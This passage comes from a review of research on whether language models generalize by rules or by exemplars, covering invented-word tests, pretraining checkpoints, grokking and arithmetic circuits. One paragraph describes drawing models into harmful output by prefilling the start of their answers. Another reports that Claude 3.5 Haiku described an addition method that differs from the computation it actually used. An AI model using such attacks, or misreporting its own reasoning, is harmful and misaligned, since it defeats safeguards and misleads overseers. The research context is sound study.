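Accuracy does not show that they found the same rules. Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time, and on the feature rules, the stated rule matched 96.3 percent of the labels GPT-4 gave. Its final stated rule was equivalent to the true rule for 44.1 percent of the feature rules and for none of the others. For "same color as another object," GPT-4 ended with a list of large circles, medium triangles, and small circles that were not green, which accounted for only 39 percent of the labels it had seen. The list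 is a rule because it sets a condition on features, but it mostly combines features of earlier positive examples, so it is somewhere between a rule and a set of exemplars.

Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B on human responses, and it then explained 84.8 percent of the variation in people's responses to new lists of objects. The best earlier model, which builds rules out of logical operators, explained less. Fine-tuning on the correct answers instead made Gemma more accurate, but it then explained only 57.6 percent. The version fine-tuned on human responses also fit people's responses well on 20 rules left out of its training, which shared parts with the other rules. But fine-tuning brought no improvement on two rules about majorities and minorities. None of the other 112 rules involved such conditions.

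Other comparisons with people are just as uneven. According to *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini generalized much as adults do in an artificial word-formation task and learned a simple invented grammar much as people did, but it was rigid or exemplar-based on a pattern that depended on context. People also don't use a single fixed strategy. In an experiment in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), a prototype model fitted people's choices better early in learning, and an exemplar model fitted them better later.

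### Changes during pretraining

The order in which a model acquires the two kinds of knowledge is evidence on this question, but it may not settle it. In 2026, Jian and Manning studied this order in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Its predictions after verbs like "give" and "sell" came to differ from those after verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before its predictions after verbs within each class began to differ from one another. They concluded that the model learned the abstract classes first.

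Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner without any abstractions can produce the same order. Their simulated learners keep separate word statistics for each verb and share nothing between verbs. One of them, whose estimates move smoothly toward the true statistics, appeared to learn classes first in 85 percent of 5,400 runs. This happens because the test for classes detects any consistent difference, however small, while the test for individual verbs requires the difference to reach a fixed size. Another learner could show either order, depending on how strongly single observations affected it. The order Jian and Manning observed is therefore weak evidence of abstraction.

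A model may not keep a stable strategy once it has learned one. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints, versions saved during pretraining, from two families of open models. One type of prompt contained 32 simple sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. OLMo3-32B answered 81 percent of these final sums correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

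Another test used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned in training. The prompt labeled positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive," and the model had to label new reviews the same way. From one checkpoint to the next, models repeatedly switched between following the prompt and giving the usual labels. Larger models followed the prompt more often, but they also switched.

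Accuracy on standard versions of such tasks was steady throughout, so ordinary evaluation noise does not explain the switching. A single unlucky training step does not explain it either, because one more step hardly changed the answers. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial mechanisms compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails.

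They describe this as switching between pattern-matching and generalization, which differs from the contrast between exemplars and rules because "Add one to the last answer" is also a rule, though not the intended one. The switches were also mostly specific to a task. Even with two sets of film reviews with reversed labels, success on one correlated only moderately (0.43) with success on the other. But if a model's behavior can change this much within 20 billion tokens, a partial-exposure test on one checkpoint may not describe the next.

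The choice of checkpoint can also matter for safety. Wen and colleagues picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training, which included examples of safe behavior. They then tried to draw each model into a harmful response by writing the beginning of its answer. The earlier checkpoint scored 53 percent for resisting this attack, and the later one scored 21 percent.

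## Made-up words and everyday categories

The partial-exposure test requires control over the training data, which researchers rarely have for a large language model's pretraining. Without that control, they can train a simple rule learner and a simple exemplar learner on the same data as the language model, then test all three on the same new items. If the language model's answers agree more often with one learner's, that is some evidence that it generalizes the way that learner does.

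Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* to study how a model turns adjectives into nouns. English speakers often do this by adding -ity or -ness, as in "availability" and "selfishness." The researchers chose GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile, is public.

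Hofmann and colleagues used invented adjectives so that GPT-J could not simply recall their nouns. A program generated 50 for each of four endings, with words such as "tegornable," "friquish," "cormasive" and "momogorous." None of the 200 adjectives or their possible nouns occurs in the Pile. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek word forms, points out that language models given an invented word sometimes answer with the form of a common real word instead. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the probabilities that GPT-J gave to two nouns, such as "friquishness" and "friquishity." They averaged the results over 12 prompts.

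### Two learners and two ways of counting

The rule learner, the Minimal Generalization Learner (MGL), builds its rules from pairs of words. From "sensitive, sensitivity" and "active, activity," for example, it can keep what the adjectives share and form the rule "add -ity after -tive." Merging more pairs produces broader rules. Each rule's reliability score is the share of matching adjectives for which it gives the right noun, adjusted downward if few adjectives match. For a new adjective, the MGL applies only the most reliable matching rule.

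The exemplar learner is the GCM, which here compares adjectives by their sound and chooses the suffix with the higher total similarity.

Hofmann and colleagues ran each learner in two versions. One counts every distinct word once, while the other counts every occurrence, so that a noun appearing 1,000 times in the Pile has 1,000 times the weight of a noun appearing once. Linguists call distinct words "types" and occurrences "tokens." (This is a different sense of "token" from the pieces of text that a language model reads.)

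The table shows how many nouns of each kind the Pile contains and how often each learner chose the same suffix as GPT-J, in percent.

| Ending | Nouns in -ity / -ness | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
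| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The first two endings, -able and -ish, cannot show whether GPT-J applies rules or retrieves stored examples. Every adjective in -ish takes -ness, so the rule and the stored neighbors of a new -ish adjective both predict -ness. All four learners always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish, so their scores only measure how often GPT-J did the same. Many earlier studies found that language models follow regular patterns of grammar, such as matching a verb to its subject, and took this as evidence of rules. An exemplar model would usually predict the same behavior.

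Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either -ity or -ness, and the rule and exemplar learners agreed on only 54 percent of the invented ones. For "pepulative," the MGL's most reliable matching rule adds -ity after -tive, so both of its versions chose "pepulativity." The type-based GCM also chose -ity, and in the Pile, 88 adjectives ending in -lative have a noun in -ity and 27 have one in -ness. But some of the words most similar to "pepulative" have very common nouns in -ness, such as "manipulativeness," which occurs 1,544 times, compared with 26 for "manipulativity." The token-based GCM and GPT-J both chose "pepulativeness."

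A simplified calculation shows how counting occurrences can change the more probable suffix from -ity to -ness. Suppose "manipulative" has a similarity of 0.5 to "pepulative," and all the other adjectives in -lative have a similarity of 0.05. If each noun counts once, -ity gets 87 × 0.05 + 0.5, or 4.85, and -ness 26 × 0.05 + 0.5, or 1.8, so the probability of -ity is 0.73. Now suppose each noun not formed from "manipulative" occurs 100 times. Counting occurrences gives -ity 435 + 13, or 448, and -ness 130 + 772, or 902. The probability of -ness is then 0.67, mostly because "manipulativeness" is common.

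### Words the model had seen

Given these results, GPT-J could still use analogy for variable endings and rules for regular ones. Some linguists propose that people use both methods, producing "walked" by a rule but remembering "sang." To test whether GPT-J does too, Hofmann and colleagues used 48,995 real adjectives with ten different endings. For 89.5 percent of them, GPT-J preferred whichever noun is more common in the Pile. The figure was still 84.2 percent for adjectives ending in -ive, where the ending is a poor guide to the noun, so GPT-J must retain information about many individual nouns.

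They then selected adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log probability between the noun that occurs and the one that does not, and compared rare nouns (up to 10 occurrences) with common ones (more than 100). Confidence was higher for common nouns with every prompt and every adjective ending, even -ish and -less. If GPT-J formed "selfishness" by a rule each time and never stored the result, the noun's frequency should make no difference.

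The percentage increase was also larger for endings that are more evenly split between -ity and -ness, and the evenness of the split accounted for 75 percent of the variation. An exemplar account explains this well, because a strong memory of one noun adds little when all the similar words take -ness, but matters more when some of them take -ity. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule, and that its regular behavior is one end of a continuum.

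This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Training a language model raises the probability of the text it is trained on, so a noun that appears often in that text should become more probable regardless of how the model forms new ones. Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model might memorize examples but generalize only by rules, and a frequency effect on memorized nouns does not rule that out. The effect does count against the theory that regular forms leave no trace in memory. The link with evenly split endings may also be partly arithmetic, because GPT-J was already more confident about the regular endings. If high frequency added 2 units of confidence everywhere, a confidence of 4 would rise by 50 percent but a confidence of 10 by only 20 percent.

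### What people count

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The type-based GCM predicted the majority's choice best, matching it for 76 percent of the adjectives in -ive and 64 percent of those in -ous. The type-based MGL matched it for 72 and 56 percent, and GPT-J for 63 and 50 percent. GPT-4, a much larger model, matched it for 44 and 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

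Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to what people and models count. Earlier research found that people extend a pattern according to how many distinct words follow it, so a person counts "manipulativeness" as one word however often it occurs. GPT-J and GPT-4 both agreed more closely with the learners that count every occurrence (tokens) than with those that count distinct words (types). For adjectives in -ous, GPT-4 matched the token-based GCM on 80 percent and the type-based GCM on 64 percent, according to the preprint of the study.

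A comparison of rare words supports the same conclusion. People rate a rare word as more familiar if they recognize its parts, as in "precancellation." GPT-J gave rare words with recognizable parts a lower average probability than other rare words. But probability is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a model trained to predict text should closely match word frequencies.

The human judgments are a weak standard for the variable endings, -ive and -ous. Eleven people judged each adjective, and the preprint shows that they barely agreed on these endings. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (complete agreement), they scored 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, compared with 0.90 for -ish. Thirteen of the 22 participants preferred -ity after -ous and nine preferred -ness, so another group might well have produced different majorities. The comparison between GPT-J and GPT-4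 is also imperfect, because OpenAI did not provide access to GPT-4's probabilities and the researchers had to ask it directly to choose a noun.

*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) also found that transformers extend patterns differently from people. It tested five designs on 15 invented verbs that people had inflected in an earlier experiment. The transformers produced the expected stem 43 to 49 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people. But when irregular verbs of the relevant kind made up 90 percent of the training verbs instead of 10 percent, all five did worse on the invented verbs. A learner that extends a pattern according to how many words follow it should have done better with more such verbs.

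This doesn't show that people use rules where models use analogy, since an exemplar model also fitted the human choices best. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that human language does not rest on rules. They think speakers know a vast network of "constructions," learned pairings of form and function, some fully fixed and others with open slots. A slot constrains what fills it, but flexibly enough that English speakers, who normally put a length of time before "ago," understand "three rest stops ago." A rule for combining a color with a noun would handle "green cube" but not "green card," and a rule for "twice" would not capture that "think twice" means to hesitate. Constructions are sensitive to frequency and similarity, and Weissweiler and colleagues treat rule-like patterns as a limiting case.

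If they are right, departing from strict grammatical rules may make a language model more humanlike. But their argument is about natural language, and they accept that mathematics, logic and programming depend on rules that apply regardless of content. The refund limit in the earlier example is closer to those cases, since it should hold however unusual the request is.

### What a better fit shows

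The exemplar model's lead over the rule model is small. For -ive, the token-based GCM beat the best version of the MGL by 2.6 percentage points, or about one adjective in 50, which was not statistically significant. For -ous, the lead was 4.6 points, or about two adjectives in 50, and was significant. GPT-4's answers matched the token-based GCM better than the token-based MGL by similar margins, one adjective for -ive and two for -ous.

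Whether a learner counted types or tokens mattered more than whether it used rules or exemplars. Switching from types to tokens raised the GCM's score by 6.6 points for -ive and 9.3 for -ous, and the type-based GCM was the worst of the four learners on both endings. So the results support the token-based GCM, not exemplar models in general. Even the best learner failed to predict about 30 percent of GPT-J's choices. That learner uses only the sounds of words, while GPT-J can also use their meanings.

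Hofmann and colleagues tested only one rule learner, which uses a single rule for each case. A learner that combined several matching rules might capture narrow patterns, such as a tendency toward -ness after "-pulative," and agree with GPT-J more often. Narrower rules are also harder to distinguish from stored examples. The results show that GPT-J does not behave like this rule learner on variable endings, but they do not establish the study's conclusion that rules play no part.

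Which account best explains people's choices can depend on which models are compared. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* compared several models of people's choices in a category-learning experiment. The GCM, an exemplar model, was the best explanation for an estimated 24 percent of people, a rule model for 20 percent, and a transformer trained on thousands of realistic categorization problems for 32 percent. As the transformer got more practice, the GCM also fitted its choices increasingly well, though nobody had built the GCM's formula into it.

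Another limitation is that GPT-J and GPT-4 are far behind current systems. In the word-ending test by Yang and colleagues, newer models often combined definitions where older ones copied the nearest example. One of the models that copied, Pythia-12B, was trained on the Pile, as GPT-J was. Nobody can fully repeat the nominalization study on a leading commercial model, because its training data is secret, but some open models with public training data are now much stronger than GPT-J.

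A fit is also weak evidence of how the network produces its answers. GPT-J may treat "pepulative" like "manipulative" without comparing the two, as with the splashes in Hahn and Chater's pond example. Deleting "manipulativeness" from the Pile and retraining would at least show whether GPT-J's answer depends on that word.

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) did this for the English choice between "a" and "an," which depends on the sound that follows. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the researchers found a direction (a particular way of changing the numbers together) that carries information about sound. They invented a token by drawing a typical list of numbers and setting its component along that direction to a chosen value. They put the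 token into a Chinese sentence and had the model translate it into English. Changing only that component strongly shifted the choice of article in all three models tested.

The models had never seen the invented token, so they could not have memorized an article for it. This is direct evidence that they use an abstract feature shared by many words. The pattern is a regular one, for which inputs and outputs alone could not distinguish the accounts. The result does not prove that the models apply a strict rule, because an exemplar model that gives nearly all its attention to one feature would respond in much the same way. The experiment also did not show that the rest of the token's representation has no effect.

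### Prototypes and exemplars in model representations

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal representations to compare exemplars with prototypes. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model, a list of definitions paired with the words they define, followed by a definition without its word. After 24 examples, the model supplied the right word for 89 percent of everyday objects. They took the numbers in the model's second-to-last layer, just before it produced the word, as its representation of the object.

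They then tried to sort 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food, using these representations. The prototype method averaged the representations of each category's other members and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. The exemplar method assigned each object according to its nearest neighbors among the individual objects. With 48 examples in the prompt, the prototype method was right for 90.9 percent of objects and the exemplar method for 87.5 percent, a difference of about 33 objects. On an earlier version of the categories, the scores were 92.4 and 88.6 percent.

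The result shows that members of a category lie close together in Llama's representations, and that an average is a slightly better guide to them than individual neighbors. It does not show that Llama categorizes by prototype, because the researchers applied both methods from outside and scored them against categories chosen by people, without asking the model to categorize anything. Averaging also cancels out peculiarities of individual members, which would help the prototype method whatever the model does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text.

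The "exemplars" in this comparison are not training instances either. The model's representation of a hamster already summarizes everything it learned about hamsters from a vast number of passages. That representation could be both an exemplar of the category "animal" and a prototype of hamsters. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the model retains particular passages.

In a more direct test of what the model does, from the same study, Xu and colleagues put the definition they were about to ask about into the prompt, paired with a wrong label such as a random letter. With no other examples, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct pairs for other objects, it gradually switched to the right word, even though the mislabeled definition was still in the prompt. A model that always followed the most similar example would have kept copying. A smaller version,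 Llama 3 8B, also shifted toward the right word but did not fully recover, especially when the wrong label was a letter or a meaningless string.

### Fast airplanes and broken airplanes

Everyday categories also let people draw conclusions about their members. Someone who knows that airplanes are fast expects a red airplane to be fast, but not one with a broken engine. A strict rule, "if it is an airplane, it is fast," would get the second case wrong. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) study how language models learn such knowledge. They tested ten Pythia models and two OLMo 3 models, all with public training data, on 199 category-feature pairs. The pairs include features of objects ("lemons, yellow") and stereotypes about nationality and gender.

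For each pair, they measured how probable the feature was as the next word, relative to the model's most probable next word. They varied the beginning of the sentence in five ways. If the model's knowledge is flexible, "fast" should be most probable after "airplanes with strong engines are," followed in order by "airplanes are," "red airplanes are," "airplanes with broken engines are" and "slow airplanes are." The results for "airplanes are" and "red airplanes are" may be about equal, because color is irrelevant to speed.

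Larger models did not come closer to this order overall. In the smallest Pythia model, the plain sentence scored at least about as high as the one with an irrelevant detail for 71 percent of pairs, and this rose to 96 percent in two of the larger models. But the share of pairs for which a helpful detail raised the score fell from 82 percent to about 50 percent, or chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the plain statement more strongly. At every size, models scored the "broken engines" sentence above the contradictory "slow airplanes" one for only 10 to 24 percent of pairs.

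They then looked for explanations in the training text, using another language model to sort passages by how each one expressed a fact. Facts often stated in plain, repeated form tended to score worse, and facts often tied to a supporting context tended to score better. But these correlations were weak. None was above 0.21, and only two were significant after correction for the number of tests.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. Mun and colleagues trained a model with 68 million parameters from scratch on children's stories, adding two invented facts, that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast. Each training set expressed the facts in a different way. When the training set simply repeated the facts, adding an irrelevant detail to a plain sentence did not raise the probability of the feature 90 percent of the time, but adding a helpful detail raised it only 3 percent of the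 time. When the training set gave contexts that explained why the feature was present or absent, a helpful detail raised the probability 62 percent of the time, but an irrelevant detail did not raise it only 35 percent of the time.

Training on a mixture of all the ways of expressing the facts gave the best overall score, 51 percent of the expected orderings, compared with 47 percent for repetition alone, 45 percent for individual examples alone and about 41 percent for unexplained exceptions alone. These differences are small, and ordering the sentences at random would get about 50 percent. Results differed widely between comparisons. In every training condition, the model scored an irrelevant detail above a weakening one at least 86 percent of the time, but scored a weakening detail above a contradiction at most 13 percent of the time.

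Similar wording could explain much of this. "Red airplanes are" and "slow airplanes are" each add one word to "airplanes are", while "airplanes with broken engines are" adds three. A model that scored sentences by their resemblance to the repeated one would pass the comparison between red airplanes and broken engines but fail the one between broken engines and slow airplanes. It would also score the strong-engine sentence below the plain one, as the model trained on repetition nearly always did. Mun and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require sentences of matching length and wording. If this explanation is correct, repeating a general statement word for word taught the model a sentence to match against rather than a rule about the things it describes.

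## Arithmetic inside the network

Researchers who see only a model's answers have to infer what produced them. Because everyone agrees on the correct rule for arithmetic, researchers can look inside a network for the steps of that rule, or for another process that gives the same sums. They can then disable what they find and see whether the answers change.

### Addition on a dial

The best-understood case began with a 2022 study in which Power and colleagues trained small transformers on simple algorithmic tasks, withholding some of the problems. The networks soon answered every training problem correctly but did badly on the withheld ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on the withheld problems often rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

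Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered such a network. It did addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network, a one-layer transformer, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly learned those pairs, but could answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

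By then the network was adding numbers as if by turning the hand of a dial with 113 marks. If the hand moves 14 marks for each unit, the number 3 is a turn of 42 marks. To add two numbers, the hand makes one turn and then the other, and its final position gives the sum. The network used five such dials, on which the hand moved 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit.

It does this with trigonometry. It starts by converting each number a into the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is the number of marks per unit. It then combines the two numbers with identities from school mathematics:

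cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five dials. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, because turning the hand back by c then returns it exactly to its starting point.

A single dial would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On the dial with 14 marks per unit, eight units make 112 marks, one short of a full circle. For 100 + 20, the wrong answer 15 therefore scores 0.998 on that dial, while the right answer, 7, scores 1. If all five dials count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores about 1.4.

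A description can fit a network's answers even if the network doesn't compute them that way, just as Newton's laws describe the planets' motion though planets don't calculate anything. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the procedure the network uses. They found the expected wave patterns in the weights and throughout the network's activity. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, a formula using one dial accounted for most of the activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas left the network's accuracy unchanged.

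They also removed parts of the network's output scores. The error rose greatly when they removed any one of the five dials, and fell by 70 percent when they removed everything else. So the network relied on this procedure, and the other contributions to its scores were slightly harmful overall.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could track it through training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually switched to using the dials on those pairs but still failed on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the next phase, as the memorized answers faded. Someone who tested the network's answers after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorized the training pairs, when it already contained most of a general procedure.

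The change depends on weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights during training. The dials need smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay pushes the network toward them. Without it or something similar, the networks never grokked this task. With a large enough training set, there was no delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, reports that researchers used this picture of two competing mechanisms to predict that a network could also lose its ability to generalize, and that experiments confirmed the prediction. It adds that grokking also occurs in non-algorithmic tasks.

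### A bag of heuristics

The network with the dials only did addition. A general language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, and the result looks much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, including GPT-J, the model from the experiment with invented adjectives. The researchers used short problems that the models answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =".

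Researchers identified the parts of the model that mattered by running it on one problem, replacing one component's output with its output from a different problem, and measuring how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, or 1.5 percent of the neurons there, were enough to produce the right answers.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they put it ahead of every other number.

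Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer.

They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. The individual heuristics are closer to rules than to exemplars. For example, the neuron for results from 150 to 180 can respond to any of the about 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 that have a result in that range. But no single neuron contains a rule for subtraction, and the heuristics aren't guaranteed to produce the right answer together. On average, more heuristics applied to problems the model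 got wrong than to problems it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

The heuristics also developed differently from the dials. In Pythia-6.9B, they were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic. They accumulated gradually from then on, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

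The researchers looked for patterns that people can recognize, so their list may not match how the computation is divided within the network. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which rules out adding digit by digit. Models that read each digit separately might work differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, describes something closer to the dials. They found that language models represent numbers along a helix, a coil on which position around the circle repeats as on a dial while height increases with the number's size. In their account, a model adds two numbers by combining their positions to get the position of the sum. The two accounts may describe the same process, since Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues started from the neurons that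 produce the answer. But some heuristics, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not correspond to any dial.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute breaks the network's activity into "features," each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing, and the researchers mapped how these features influence one another. Because the substitute is approximate, they checked important steps by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

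The model computes the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates its size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path deals only with last digits. A feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5." The model combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

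Nothing in this process carries a 1, and the estimate does not have to be exact. Any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which has the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. If the model adds this way, many of its mistakes should be off by exactly 10. (When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Its explanation resembled what people write about addition, and did not match the computation they had traced.)

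The last-digit path is a memorized table of last-digit pairs, not of exemplars. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so each entry covers 100 sums. An entry applies whenever the last digits match, whatever the tens digits are. It therefore has the two properties that Hahn and Chater use to distinguish rules from similarity, strict matching and abstraction, so we can regard it as a small rule. The size path uses partial matching, as similarity does, because its features respond to a range of nearby numbers, but it doesn't compare 36 + 59 with other sums the model has seen. The circuit combines small rules with graded estimates, and neither path requires a stored copy of "36 + 59 = 95."

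The best evidence that the table works by rule comes from text that looks nothing like a sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year next. The journal's volumes are numbered from 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. That calculation meets the condition for the same table entry as "36 + 59 =." When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

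### Separating memorization from reasoning

Tracing one sum at a time is slow. Another approach is to divide a whole model's weights into those used to recite training text and those used for more general work. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

Their method uses the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The loss curves sharply in a direction (a particular way of changing many weights together) if a small change to the weights in that direction makes predictions much worse. For a single memorized passage, the loss curves sharply in a few directions that matter little to other text. Averaged over about 20 million tokens, the loss is almost flat in those directions but remains curved in directions that many texts depend on. Merullo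 and colleagues therefore deleted the flattest directions from three of the model's 32 layers.

After the change, the share of a set of memorized passages that the model could complete word for word fell from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows how much of its original performance it kept on various kinds of task.

| Task | Performance kept |
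|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The alteration reduced performance on mathematics more than on factual recall, often by causing errors in the calculation itself. In one word problem, the altered model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

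The method sorts directions by how widely the model uses them, not by whether they implement a rule, so this result doesn't show that the model had memorized its sums. Even a mechanism that did arithmetic perfectly would help a general language model with only a small share of all text, so it might also look flat on average and be removed. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions may contain precise machinery as well as memorized answers. Their results on facts also fit the explanation that the method removes what the model uses less widely. Accuracy barely changed for some very common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent for a rare type, the chief executives of companies.

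The same method had a surprising effect on an image network trained with random labels on 10 percent of its pictures. Before the change, the network gave the memorized wrong label for 82 percent of those pictures and the true label for about 10 percent. Afterward, it gave the memorized label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent. The network could evidently still recognize most of the pictures it had learned to mislabel.

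Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same thing in arithmetic and looked at how it happens. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had wrong answers with every digit changed. At first the model gave the correct answers to these sums, even though it had never seen those answers. It learned the wrong answers later, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still answering new sums almost perfectly.

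Even then, the model partly computed the right answer before giving the wrong one. Du and colleagues read out the answer's first digit from the model's intermediate layers. On sums with a memorized wrong answer, the readout from the third of four layers gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized digit about a tenth of the time. In the last layer, it gave only the memorized digit. The model stored these exceptions by slightly shifting the responses of neurons that also took part in ordinary addition, rather than by keeping a separate table.

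Du and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. When they removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal activity, the model got worse at reproducing the wrong answers it had memorized, though its ability to answer new questions correctly fell more. A model that had simply memorized an answer would not need to identify the mentor.

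These exceptions did little damage to the model's addition in general. They may still have affected very similar sums, as an exemplar account predicts when stored examples have wrong answers. The model saw 2,000 wrong answers among 16 million possible sums, so fewer than one new sum in 100 would differ from a wrong one by a single digit. A model could get all of those wrong and still score above 99 percent. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the model on those sums alone.

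Du's model generalized first and memorized later, the reverse of grokking. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that memorization and generalization developed together in the Pythia models. Within the first 1 percent of training, Pythia-1B became better at predicting passages it would eventually memorize than similar passages. After 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, it predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in those eventually memorized passages correctly, and its score on a test of basic grammar was only then leveling off.

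Eichin and colleagues also examined why some passages need many repetitions. Training on other text tended to push the weights away from what the model had learned about passages that appeared more than five times, so it had to keep relearning them. The rarer passages it memorized faced little of this interference. The lower layers were most involved, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their results by changing layers 23 to 25 of 32. The two studies used different models and asked different questions, one about how memorization forms and the other about how to suppress it afterward, so both may be right. But they don't support the idea that a network keeps memorized text in one place. Eichin and colleagues' sample was small, with 32 passages in each group.

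### Fitting the data without finding the rule

The networks in all these cases learned to answer new problems, but sometimes a network learns to answer only the problems it was trained on. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers of four sizes to add and subtract single digits, but withheld every problem that combined 5 and 7. This resembles the partial-exposure test, since the models saw both digits in many other problems. The smallest model, with about 1,500 weights, answered the withheld problems correctly. The other three, with between 5,000 and 10 million weights, answered every training problem correctly but got all the withheld ones wrong.

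Barron and White suggest that small models have to find the underlying structure because they lack room to memorize. But the result rests on only four withheld problems, and Barron and White reported each model's best score during training. The smallest model had not learned addition in general. It got none of the new sums right when tested on problems with numbers up to 19. This was a hard test, because the model had never seen a two-digit number in a question, but someone who understood addition would pass it.

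Much larger training sets do not necessarily help. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used 13 tasks, each with a definite rule, in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. In one task, the model must decide whether the number of 1s in ten particular positions of a 100-digit string of 0s and 1s is odd or even, without being told the positions. A transformer with 75 million weights trained on 100,000 examples got all of those examples right but scored 50.7 percent on new strings, about what guessing would achieve.

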